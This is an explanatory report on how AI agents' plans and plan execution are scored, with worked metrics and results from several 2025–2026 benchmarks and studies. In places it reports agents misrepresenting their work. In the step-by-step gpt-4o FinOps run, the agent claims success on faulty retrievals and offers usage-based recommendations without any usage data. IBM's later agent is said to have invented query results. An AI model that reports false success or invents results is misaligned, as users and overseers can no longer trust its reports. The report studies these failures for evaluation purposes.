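Mistral-large's lead over Granite on recommendations (80 per cent against 60) could easily be chance, because the intervals for eight and six successes in ten runs overlap over more than half their length. Even the larger gap between gpt-4o and Granite is uncertain. gpt-4o had no failures in ten runs and Granite had four. If the two models were equally good and the four failures fell at random among the twenty runs, all four would land on the same model about 9 per cent of the time.

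The evidence for a planning gap between Granite and llama-405b is stronger. If llama-405b's 35 per cent means four matching plans, then six of its plans failed and none of Granite's did. A difference that large would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time.

These calculations treat the ten runs as independent, even though the researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, to 0. Runs still vary at this setting because of rounding in the hardware and the way servers process requests in batches, although in theory the model should always pick the most likely word and produce identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on 500 programming problems. At temperature 0, one agent built on the Qwen3-32B model solved 19.8 per cent of the problems in its worst run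 and 25.2 per cent in its best, so repeated runs are useful even at this setting.

But all ten runs used the same request, so they can show how reliably an agent handles that request but very little about how it would handle others. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through an Adobe system that searches product documentation before it answers. The system found the right page in all ten runs for 50.9 per cent of the questions and in none of them for 30.6 per cent. So for about four questions in five, an evaluator who tested only that question would have seen either a perfect score or a zero.

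The same could be true of the FinOps agent. The models might rank differently on another request, such as explaining a sudden rise in one team's bill. To find out, the researchers would need many requests, each with its own reference plan and data, which takes a lot of expert time. For a fixed number of runs, spreading them over more requests would probably be better than repeating one.

### Claims that the table does not support

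Vo and colleagues misread some of their own results. They write that gpt-4o slightly outperforms gpt-4o-mini in plan execution, but gpt-4o scored lower. They also write that planning accuracy is higher than execution accuracy for every model except llama-405b, but llama-405b also scored higher on planning (35 per cent) than on execution (22 per cent).

A more important claim is that early tool recognition is a crucial sign of success, and that models which recognise their tools in the first iteration consistently outperform the rest. Granite is a counterexample. It recognised the tools eight iterations earlier than mistral-large but did worse on plan execution, retrieval and recommendations, and no better on consolidation. Planning was the only accuracy score on which Granite did better. Without Granite, the claim depends on the two OpenAI models being better than mistral-large and llama-405b,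 which could have many causes.

The scores are weak evidence for the researchers' further conclusion that combining data is particularly difficult for open-source models. Mistral-large, which they class as proprietary, has the same consolidation score as Granite, 80 per cent, and ten runs are too few to distinguish that score from those of the OpenAI models.

The study's broadest conclusion is that with good models the agent performs about as well as a real FinOps practitioner. The experts helped write the reference plan, but the study reports no test in which a practitioner did the task and was scored in the same way. Matching the experts' plan shows that the agent can describe the work as an expert would, but the low execution scores suggest that doing the work is harder.

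### One run, step by step

The appendix contains screenshots of a run with gpt-4o, described as a complete run for this request. Some of the printout is missing. The start of the first tool result is cut off, page breaks interrupt some of the lists, and the final message stops in mid-sentence. It is also unknown whether this run was among the ten that the researchers scored. In the run as printed, the agent takes these steps:

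| Step | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists its tools and writes a plan that covers all six kinds of data | A plan close to the nine-step one |
| 2 | Asks Turbonomic for the applications | Four names: GTO-Demo, SRE-Bench, Lumyn-Dev and SRE-Bench-Evaluations |
| 3 | Asks for the entities of GTO-Demo | Twenty entities |
| 4–6 | Asks for the entities of the other three applications, one at a time | The same entities each time |
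| 7 | Merges the results | The same entities listed under every application |
| 8 | Writes recommendations and ServiceNow records | The same three actions for each application |

The first fault is in step 3. The agent correctly requests the entities of GTO-Demo, but the translated query selects only each entity's display name and identifier and omits the application name. Turbonomic therefore returns entities without filtering by application. The queries for Lumyn-Dev and SRE-Bench-Evaluations are identical, so they return the same list.

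The error is visible in the observations. The same entities appear under all four applications, even though one has "gto-demo" in its name and others have "lumyn-research" or "sre-bench". After each call, the agent writes that it has successfully retrieved that application's entities, then moves on to the next application.

The schema printed in the paper makes the application name a required argument of get_entities, so the check before execution should have rejected a query without one. But the queries in the run also use different function and field names from the printed schema, so the demonstration probably ran on another version, in which the application name was optional or missing.

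In step 7, the agent accurately merges the wrong data. An evaluator would find no errors in the merged list when checking it against the tool results, but would find serious errors when checking it against the true list of entities for each application. The consolidation metric needs to specify which comparison to use, but it doesn't.

The second, separate fault is that no call in the printed run fetches the data the plan calls for: optimisation actions from Turbonomic, then spending anomalies, rightsizing advice and commitment discounts from Apptio. The agent begins its final message by saying it will first need to obtain the recommended actions for each entity, but then lists actions anyway. It recommends moving the first entity to a smaller machine, scaling down the second "based on current usage", and having someone evaluate the third for potential savings. The agent had no usage figures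 on which to base this advice.

After all the printed retrievals, the agent says it still needs the actions, which suggests that it had not fetched them. Its recommendations also contain no prices, usage levels or estimated savings, which they might have included if the agent had seen Apptio's data. Missing screenshots could still, in principle, show calls that fetched the actions.

The agent repeats the three recommendations under all four applications, so the message has twelve proposed records for three entities. For the remaining seventeen entities, it only tells the reader to continue similarly. No call to ServiceNow appears, so the records may exist only as text in the answer. The answer also includes no costs, so the user still doesn't know whether the new product fits the budget.

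Most of the eight metrics would miss these problems. The agent recognised its tools at once and wrote a sensible plan, so it would score well on tool recognition latency and probably on planning accuracy. The proposed records name an entity, give its identifier and state an action, so they could pass as valid. The definition of recommendation accuracy doesn't require the action to come from the data.

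The task completion rate would reflect the missing calls. At most two of the six kinds of retrieval succeeded, or 33 per cent, compared with gpt-4o's average of 90 per cent, so this run was either unusually poor or not one of the ten runs. But the metric would still count the entity retrieval as a success if it includes any call that returns data without an error. An evaluator has to check the query's arguments or compare the result with the correct list to find that fault.

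Plan execution accuracy should also mark the run as a failure, because the agent skipped several steps. But neither score shows an engineer what to repair. The trace suggests requiring the application name in entity queries and preventing the analysis agent from recommending an action that no tool returned.

gpt-4o's perfect recommendation score may hide other runs like this one. gpt-4o-mini's gives more reason for doubt, since every run produced valid records while about four retrievals in ten failed. Some of those records may have been well founded, because an agent can make a sound recommendation from part of the data. To know how many, the researchers could have compared each recommendation with the savings opportunities they had put into the mock data.

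### IBM's later agent

Another IBM team scored only its agent's final answers. *Agentic Solutions for IT Financial Operations* (Turkkan, Murali and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about cloud bills. The team tested it on six FinOps scenarios from ITBench, IBM's benchmark for IT work, with ten runs per scenario. A run scored 100 if the output matched the correct values and 0 otherwise. The best version reached up to 90 per cent accuracy.

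That is much higher than the benchmark's early results. When Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) first released *ITBench*, it had only two FinOps scenarios, one about a cost alert with its threshold set too low and one about software that created too many copies of a program. Their agents resolved neither. In the version published that July, Jha and colleagues reported that agents resolved 25.8 per cent of the FinOps scenarios, excluding those about detecting anomalies. The scenarios changed between these tests, so the three figures do not measure progress on the same tasks. The 90 per cent is also not comparable with the 100 per cent for gpt-4o's recommendations, because that score required valid records but not correct values.

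Turkkan and colleagues had no scores for separate stages, but they read traces to decide what to change. Their first version was a ReAct agent that wrote database queries with a custom tool. It often chose the wrong columns and invented results to fill the required format. Rewriting the prompts based on its traces helped only the Llama models, because those traces came from Llama 3.3 70B. A better query tool then improved accuracy for every model, though complex questions still caused problems. The fourth version breaks a question into simpler parts, fetches data with short queries and does the harder calculations in Python.

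The runs that still failed contained invalid queries or code, unnecessary repeat calls, and queries that ran without error but used the wrong column or value. The paper doesn't report how often each fault occurred. Stage scores could have shown this, and whether each new version removed the fault it was meant to fix.

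## How is a plan scored?

An evaluator can score a plan before the agent acts on it, either by comparing it with a reference plan or by asking a judge whether it would work. When the evaluator uses a reference plan, as in the IBM study, a sound plan can get full marks or none depending on what counts as a match.

### Two plans under five rules

Suppose the reference plan for a cloud-cost review has six steps:

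- A: list the company's applications
- B: find the machines behind each application
- C: fetch unusual spending on those machines
- D: fetch the discounts available for them
- E: merge the results
- F: write the recommendations

One agent proposes A, B, D, C, E, F. It fetches the discounts before the unusual spending, which makes no difference because neither step needs the other's result. Another agent proposes A, B, C, E, D, F. It merges the results before fetching the discounts, so the merged data will not include them. A useful metric should reject only the second plan.

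Exact match is the strictest rule. If the reference is G = (g₁, …, gₙ) and the agent's plan is S = (s₁, …, sₘ), then

EM = 1[m = n and sᵢ = gᵢ for every i].

Both plans score 0. Exact match is cheap and repeatable, but it is only fair when a task has a single legal order.

Precision and recall ignore order and treat each plan as a set of steps. Precision is the share of the agent's steps that are in the reference, recall is the share of the reference steps that the agent included, and F1 combines them:

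P = |S ∩ G| / |S|, R = |S ∩ G| / |G|, F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Both plans contain all six steps and nothing else, so all three scores are 1. An agent that left out the discounts would have a recall of 5/6, and one that added an unnecessary seventh step would have a precision of 6/7.

Edit distance takes order into account. It is the lowest total cost of turning the agent's plan into the reference by deleting, inserting and substituting steps. Let D(i, j) be that cost for the first i steps of the agent's plan and the first j steps of the reference. If sᵢ = gⱼ, then D(i, j) = D(i−1, j−1). Otherwise it is the smallest of three sums:

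- D(i−1, j) + the cost of deleting sᵢ
- D(i, j−1) + the cost of inserting gⱼ
- D(i−1, j−1) + the cost of substituting gⱼ for sᵢ

The similarity score is 1 − D(m, n) / max(m, n), where D(m, n) is the edit distance and max(m, n) is the length of the longer plan. It ranges from 0 to 1. If every edit counts as 1, each of the two plans needs two substitutions and scores 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67.

Graph matching treats the steps as points and the links between them as edges, then calculates precision and recall over the edges. With E_S for the agent's edges and E_G for the reference's,

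P_edge = |E_S ∩ E_G| / |E_S|, R_edge = |E_S ∩ E_G| / |E_G|.

The result depends on what an edge means. If edges join consecutive steps, the reference has AB, BC, CD, DE and EF. The harmless plan shares AB and EF with it, and the harmful plan shares AB and BC, so both score 2/5.

Edges can instead record which steps need the results of others. The reference then has A→B, B→C, B→D, C→E, D→E and E→F, with no edge between C and D. This is a partial order, because it fixes the order of some pairs and leaves others free. A plan is valid if it contains every step and respects every edge:

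V = 1[S contains every step of G, and u comes before v for every edge u→v].

| Rule | Harmless swap (C and D) | Harmful swap (D and E) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| F1 over steps | 1 | 1 |
| Edit similarity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| F1 over consecutive pairs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Valid under the partial order | 1 | 0 |

Only the partial order distinguishes the two plans. To use it, someone has to write down the dependencies as well as the steps. It still rejects a plan that reaches the same result with different tools.

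### ReAct and plan-and-execute on satellite data

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses several of these metrics together to test agents that plan the analysis of satellite images. Its benchmark, GeoPlan-bench, has 1,244 tasks on subjects such as farming, city planning and disaster response. A language model drew up graphs of which tools depend on which. The researchers extracted paths through these graphs, and a model wrote a question that each path would answer. The reference plans are therefore mostly machine-made, although people checked the process at several points.

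Since some tools matter more than others, an LLM marks the essential ones. If K_G is the set of key tools in the reference and K_S the set in the agent's plan, then

Recall_key = |K_G ∩ S| / |K_G|, Precision_key = |K_S ∩ G| / |K_S|.

Li and colleagues intend the precision score to penalise redundant steps, but under this formula a redundant step lowers the score only if the LLM has marked it as a key tool.

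Their path similarity is an edit distance with unequal costs. Inserting or deleting a tool v costs

1 + (C_D(v) + α·C_P(v)) / 2,

where C_D is higher if many other tools directly depend on v, C_P is its PageRank (a measure of how central it is in the whole graph), and α sets the balance between them. Forgetting a central tool therefore costs more than forgetting a minor one. Substituting one tool for another costs 1 minus the similarity of their names and descriptions. In the cloud-cost example, this would probably favour the harmless swap, because two steps that fetch data have similar descriptions. But the metric would be responding to the wording, and it could be just as lenient about two similar tools that have to run in a fixed order.

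The last score comes from an LLM judge that compares two agents' plans for the same task and picks the more complete and logical one. The researchers turn the results into Elo ratings, as in chess. If agents A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the adjustment. The judge only has to say which plan is better, which is easier than giving a consistent mark out of ten. However, a rating only shows how an agent compares with the others in the test, and all of them could be poor.

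The test compared six designs on 996 tasks, all running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Key recall | Key precision | Key F1 | Path similarity | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 981 |
| ReAct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 963 |
| Plan-and-execute | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 974 |
| Debate (three agents criticise each other's plans) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1031 |
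| AFlow (learns a workflow from sample tasks) | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 993 |
| EarthAgent (the researchers' own) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 1068 |

ReAct and plan-and-execute both left out more than 60 per cent of the essential tools. Plan-and-execute was slightly better at choosing tools, but the two tied on path similarity, and ReAct was marginally ahead on the most complex tasks (0.42 against 0.40). The 11-point Elo gap means the judge would prefer the plan-and-execute version about 52 per cent of the time. ReAct has little chance to change course after an unexpected observation, because the test scores the proposed tool sequence whether or not the tools would run successfully.

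EarthAgent divides the work into three layers (obtaining data, analysing it and drawing conclusions) and chooses specialist sub-agents for each. Its rating means the judge would prefer it to ReAct about 65 per cent of the time. But the benchmark may favour EarthAgent, because the same team built both and based both on the dependencies between tools.

Two agents can have nearly the same path similarity even when one plans much worse than the other. AFlow has the same path similarity as EarthAgent, even though it missed 61 per cent of the key tools and EarthAgent missed 34 per cent. In an experiment on 70 tasks, removing EarthAgent's layers reduced its key F1 from 0.62 to 0.39, but its path similarity only fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

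### A reference made of every valid path

All the GeoPlan-bench scores except Elo compare the agent's plan with a single solution. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead computes every valid solution. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks, such as checking the status of a refund, and a library of 1,665 tools that the agent has to search. Many of the tools are unreliable variants of working ones, with descriptions that warn of the problem.

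The computation is possible because each tool has declared inputs and outputs, drawn from 56 types of information such as an order number or a purchase status. Let s be the set of information types the agent has so far. A tool τ can run only if in(τ) ⊆ s, and afterwards the agent has s′ = s ∪ out(τ).

The search for solutions works backwards from the information that the task asks for. Suppose that is a refund status. The program finds every tool that returns a refund status and, for each one, replaces that goal with whatever the tool needs as input, such as the number of a return request. If 𝒢 is the set of types still to find and s₀ is what the user has already supplied, choosing tool τ changes the set to

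𝒢′ = (𝒢 \ out(τ)) ∪ (in(τ) \ s₀).

The program repeats this until nothing is missing. It discards any set of tools that contains a smaller set that would also work, which leaves the minimal sets R₁, R₂ and so on. For each of these it lists every order in which the tools can legally run. The reference is the collection of all these sequences:

Π = Legal(R₁) ∪ Legal(R₂) ∪ …

For the cloud-cost review, Π would include both orders of the two fetching steps and any route through other tools, but not the plan that merges too early. The method depends on a complete and accurate record of what each tool needs and returns. The researchers had one because they built the tools themselves, but few companies could supply one for their own software.

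The agents in this test search for tools and call them as they go instead of writing a full plan in advance, so the scores reflect both planning and execution. One metric, which could be called on-path precision, is the share of the information types an agent obtained that are on at least one valid path. If D_run is the set of types from its successful calls and D_valid is the set of types on any path in Π, the precision is |D_run ∩ D_valid| / |D_run|.

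| Model | Tasks answered correctly | On-path precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 77% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63% | 66% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 52% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 73% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 3% | 71% |

Among the ten models tested, those with higher precision tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of 0.78), but an agent can stay mostly on valid paths without reaching the end of one, as happened with GPT-5.4-Mini. More than half of its tool calls were invalid, for example because it lacked a required input, and the precision score excludes those calls.

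Liu and colleagues also disabled some of the tools on valid paths but always left at least one path open. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to about 30 per cent when only one path remained, and to 11 per cent when that path was the longest. Replacement tools that silently returned a wrong value did more harm than those that returned an error message. After a silent failure, agents used the wrong value in a later call 42 per cent of the time.

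A complete set of paths also lets an evaluator classify individual calls. The researchers count a call as progress if it produces a new value that at least one valid path needs. With a single reference path, some of these calls would look like mistakes. In 72 per cent of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent made some progress, then took a step that did not help on any path, and never made progress again. Tool search was usually not the problem, since in the failed runs of the four models they analysed, the agent had already found a tool that would have helped before 78 per cent of its unproductive calls.

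### Letting a judge decide

When nobody can list every valid plan, a judge can assess whether the proposed plan would work. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on 4,209 cases from 22 fields, including software development, finance and travel. Depending on the case, the agent either writes a whole plan before acting or reads the record of a partly completed run and proposes the next one to three steps.

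The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, decides whether each plan is correct and also gives it one of six grades. If cᵢ is 1 for a correct plan and 0 otherwise, and gᵢ is the grade, then over N plans

correctness rate = (1/N) Σ cᵢ, average grade = (1/N) Σ gᵢ, with gᵢ ∈ {0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1}.

For a whole plan, 0.8 means a minor fault in an otherwise sound plan, 0.6 means that the plan is on the right track but lacks or mishandles one important part, and 0 means that it has no merit. The judge also marks which of six errors the plan contains:

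| Code | Error |
|---|---|
| E1 | Misunderstands the goal |
| E2 | Stops too early or leaves out part of the task |
| E3 | Breaks an explicit constraint |
| E4 | Has faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite |
| E5 | Misuses a tool |
| E6 | Invents a tool, a fact or a result |

The judge receives one correct solution, with instructions to check whether the plan would solve the task, not whether it resembles that solution. The method therefore falls between reference matching and reference-free judgement. On 720 plans that the researchers had labelled, the judge agreed with their correctness labels 92.2 per cent of the time with the solution and 80.8 per cent without it.

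The example solution may also bias the judge slightly. Among plans that the researchers considered correct, the judge rejected about 4 of the 213 that followed the example and 4 of the 54 that differed from it. The problem is much smaller than with exact match, which would have rejected all 54.

The test covered twelve models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores no longer show what the best models can do. Five of them illustrate how the measures differ:

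| Model | Whole plans correct | Average grade | Next steps correct | Whole plans that break a constraint (E3) | Whole plans with a logic error (E4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 0.91 | 77.4% | 16.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 0.89 | 80.1% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 0.86 | 77.3% | 24.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 21.8% | 0.64 | 60.2% | 44.6% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 0.62 | 57.6% | 43.7% | 36.4% |

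Four in five of GPT-4o's plans had a fault serious enough to fail, but its average grade of 0.62 suggests that many were nearly right. Reporting only the correctness rate or only the grade could hide part of this. All twelve models were better at choosing the next steps than at writing a whole plan, and the gap was much wider for the weaker models.

Other cases test planning under difficult conditions. When the researchers added two to ten tools that looked relevant but were useless for the task, GPT-5's correctness rate fell from 77 to 55 per cent on whole plans, but only from 85 to 79 per cent on next steps. A whole plan gives the model many more chances to pick a wrong tool, and one wrong choice makes the whole plan fail.

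Some tasks were impossible, so the right response was to refuse or, sometimes, to ask for what was missing. Edit distance cannot score these responses because there is no reference plan to compare them with. GPT-5 passed 80 per cent of the cases with contradictory constraints but 40 per cent of those that depended on information it could not get, such as a detail from an earlier phone call. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 16 per cent of the cases in which the researchers had removed the tools it needed.

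### Does a plan that looks good help?

Sun and colleagues tested whether better plans lead to better results. Three models each wrote plans for 200 tasks from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and 200 from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use. Gemini 3 Pro then graded each plan and described its errors. It could see the reference solution but had instructions not to reveal it. The model revised its plan once, and the researchers ran both versions. On τ²-bench, the results were:

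| Model | Correct plans, before and after revision | Average reward with no plan | With the first plan | With the revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The revised plans helped, but the gain in reward was much smaller than the gain in plan scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of correct plans almost doubled, while its average reward rose by only 0.07. Part of this gap may come from mistakes in carrying out good plans. The plan scores may also be inflated, because the revisions corrected the specific faults found during scoring. And an agent in ordinary use would not have a critic that could see the solution.

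People are also poor at recognising which plans will help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people 300 maths and trivia questions, each with two plans written by a language model. Participants chose the plan they expected to be more useful, then received one of the two at random and followed it step by step, with a calculator or a web search tool.

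The researchers measured how helpful a plan was by whether people got the answer right at the first attempt and how long they took. Since a skilled person may succeed with a bad plan, they used a statistical model from educational testing to separate the plan from the person:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β))).

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question when the person uses that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. A similar equation models the time taken. Of two plans for the same question, the one with the lower β is more helpful.

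People's preferences predicted which plan would help them more with less than 63 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Language models that judged the plans were no more accurate. A ReAct agent running on GPT-4o followed the same plans with similar tools, but its success was no better a predictor, since the plan that worked better for the agent was often not the one that worked better for people. Participants did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected, so personal taste does not explain the mismatch. People and models tended to prefer plans that were short or repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan would help.

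These results cast some doubt on pairwise judging, including the Elo ratings for the satellite tasks, because that judge also chose between plans without seeing either one carried out. They are less relevant to a judge that looks for specific errors. Balepur and colleagues had checked both plans' quality beforehand, so participants were often choosing between two workable plans, which is harder than spotting one that lacks a step. When the researchers examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent, they found that the steps in the plan were often valid but had been carried out badly.

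## How is it measured whether an agent carries out its plan?

To find out whether an agent carried out its plan, an evaluator compares the plan with the trace. Plan adherence is how far the agent takes the steps in its plan, and order faithfulness is whether it takes them in the planned order. Plan execution accuracy is how often the steps run without error. The three can differ within one run. Take the six-step plan for a cloud-cost review, in which the agent fetches unusual spending and then discounts before it merges the results:

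| Run | Steps taken | Planned order kept | Steps taken without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every step in order, but the discount query returns an error | 6 of 6 | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Takes every step without error, but fetches the discounts before the unusual spending | 6 of 6 | No | 6 of 6 |
| Skips the discounts and takes the other steps in order, without error | 5 of 6 | Yes, for the steps taken | 5 of 5 |

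Under Vo and colleagues' definition of plan execution accuracy, every step must succeed, so the first and third runs would both fail. The gap between planning and execution in their results could therefore come from skipped steps, errors, or both.

### Coding agents that receive a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, measured how closely coding agents follow a plan written by someone else. They analysed 21,120 traces from SWE-agent, a harness for repairing bugs, running on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. Most of the analysis covers 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain a plan with four phases:

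- Navigation (N): find and read the relevant files.
- Reproduction (R): write a test that fails because of the bug.
- Patch (P): edit the program.
- Validation (V): test the edited program.

Software assigns each action in the trace to a phase. A new test counts as reproduction before the first edit and as validation after it. Running existing tests falls outside the plan. Two researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the software's.

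Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and O the set of phases that appear in the run, including any that are not in the plan. L is the length of the longest series of planned phases that first appear in the right order. The scores are

phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ O| / |Φ|

order compliance: POC = L / |Φ|

phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ O|

overall compliance: PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

Three of the published runs show how this works:

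| Phases, in order of first appearance | PPC | POC | PPF | PC | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| R, N, P, V | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | No |
| N, P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | No |

A skipped phase lowers both PPC and POC, so the third run loses marks twice for each omission. The scores are also coarse, because an agent gets full credit for validation after a single quick test, and running the old tests once lowers the fidelity score as much as running them fifty times.

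With the standard plan, Devstral-small almost always went through the four phases in order but often took steps outside the plan as well. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan, but it frequently skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001 and 0.03, respectively). DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in runs that failed, though this could be due to chance. It also followed the plan more closely on harder problems, which would produce this pattern even if following the plan helped. To test whether following the plan helps, an evaluator therefore has to compare problems of similar difficulty, or change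 the plan and rerun the same problems.

### Why a poor plan did worse than none

Liu and colleagues ran the agents under eight conditions: the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with phases added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan with regular reminders.

All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, because they went through most of the same phases anyway. It was much larger for the DeepSeek models, which tended to read some files, edit the code and stop. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan least but had the largest drop without it, so a plan can help an agent that does not follow it closely.

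The researchers concluded that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini fixed notably fewer bugs when only the reproduction phase was removed, although removing the whole plan had reduced their performance only slightly. Without a plan, both models often wrote a reproduction test out of habit, but a plan that listed only the other three phases seems to have suppressed this habit, since they then wrote the test less consistently. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without the validation phase because it relied on validation tests to catch and correct bad patches.

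The conclusion does not hold equally well for every model. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only a little when the plan left out validation, but a lot when there was no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results are hard to interpret because the model often wrote tool calls in the wrong format. This happened on 349 problems when the plan left out reproduction, and the harness eventually stopped those runs. It also happened on 413 problems when the researchers only added a summary at the end, a change that barely affected the other models.

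Extra phases did not help much either. One plan added a first step of running the project's existing tests. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs with this plan, probably because the long test output led it to work on problems with the test setup instead of the bug.

The reordered plan put the patch before the reproduction test, but Devstral-small still wrote the test first. Its order compliance in successful runs was 0.75, which is exactly the score for following the old order, because only three of the four phases in N, R, P, V can be in the order N, P, R, V. The model therefore seems to have ignored the only instruction that changed, yet its overall compliance was still 0.84. Its near-perfect order scores with the standard plan may also be due more to habit than to the instructions, so a plan that conflicts with an agent's habits is a better test of whether it follows plans.

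The harness gave reminders by reinserting the standard plan into the context every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance clearly improved. Liu and colleagues explain that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. Much of that benefit would not show up in their metric, because reading an irrelevant directory still counts as navigation.

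Some of the differences between conditions are due to chance. When the researchers repeated the standard plan three times, between 287 and 401 of the 497 problems had the same outcome each time, depending on the model. The reminders still helped when the researchers analysed only those problems. Compliance was about 13 per cent lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but that comparison rests on only 31 problems.

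### Agents that write their own plan

Oota and colleagues studied plans that agents write for themselves. Their first condition is a plain ReAct agent, and their second adds a written plan to the context of the same loop. In the third, the model chooses one of four planning modes, and the software passes the task to an executor, a control program built for that mode:

| Mode | What the executor does |
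|---|---|
| Predefined | Follows a complete plan without changing it |
| Sequential | Takes one step, then revises the rest of the plan if necessary |
| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals, gives them to separate workers and combines the results |
| Search | Carries out up to four alternative plans, each from a fresh start, and has an LLM judge choose the best run |

The researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on the household tasks of ALFWorld, the web tasks of Mind2Web and WebArena, and the bugs of SWE-bench Verified.

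A rule-based verifier checked whether the agents in the second condition kept to their plans. It discarded any text in the plan that didn't describe an action, then matched the remaining steps to the actions in the trace, using rules written for each benchmark. An agent passed only if every step had a match and the matches were in the planned order, though it could take extra actions in between. In one example, the agent planned to go to the countertop, take a mug, clean it in the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It had to visit a second countertop to find the mug, but this would not count against it.

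The table gives the percentage of runs that kept the planned structure, as a range across the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

The lowest overall figure is Gemma's 12 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Agents with a hierarchical plan did especially badly on ALFWorld, where they kept the plan's structure in at most 11 per cent of runs. Those plans were also longer than average, which may partly explain the result.

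Longer plans would fail more often even if agents never lost track of them, because a single missed step makes the whole plan fail. If an agent takes each step as planned with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, it completes a four-step plan 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴) and a nine-step plan 13 per cent (0.8⁹). The decline on Mind2Web is roughly this steep. The decline on ALFWorld is steeper, so something else must be involved, possibly the limit of 24 actions per run, which leaves less room for detours when the plan is long.

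These percentages are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent kept to a plan. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The verifier's kappa with each of them was about as low (0.31 and 0.34). So the verifier is about as reliable as a second person, but neither is reliable enough to settle whether a particular run kept to its plan.

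### Did enforcing the plan improve the results?

DeepSeek-V4 succeeded more often with an executor built for its planning mode than with a written plan and a ReAct loop, except on WebArena, where its own choice of mode did slightly worse:

| Benchmark | Plain ReAct | ReAct with a written plan | Executor for the mode the model chose | Best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.92 (search) |
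| Mind2Web | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.44 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 (search) |

Using the best single mode for every task nearly doubled the written plan's success rate on ALFWorld (0.92 against 0.48), but added only eight percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (0.44 against 0.36). The gains were smaller when the model chose the mode itself. On SWE-bench Verified, the written plan did slightly worse than no plan, so the best mode beat plain ReAct by only about six points. Poor plans probably don't explain the 0.48 on ALFWorld, since an LLM judge rated the plans 2.84 out of 3 on average.

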